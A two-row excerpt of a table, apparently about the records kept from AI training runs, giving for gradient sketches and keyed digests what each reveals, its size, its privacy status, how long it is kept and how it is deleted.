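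| Gradient sketches | Data or rewards, with low reliability | 200 MB per update (E) | Uncertain (E); treat as personal (J) | As long as the rollouts (J) | Delete the person's sketches (J) |
| Keyed digests or commitments | Whether the other records are genuine | 32 bytes each for a common type (J) | Yes, while the original or the key survives (L) | Ten years (J) | Destroy the key or secret value along with the original (L) |
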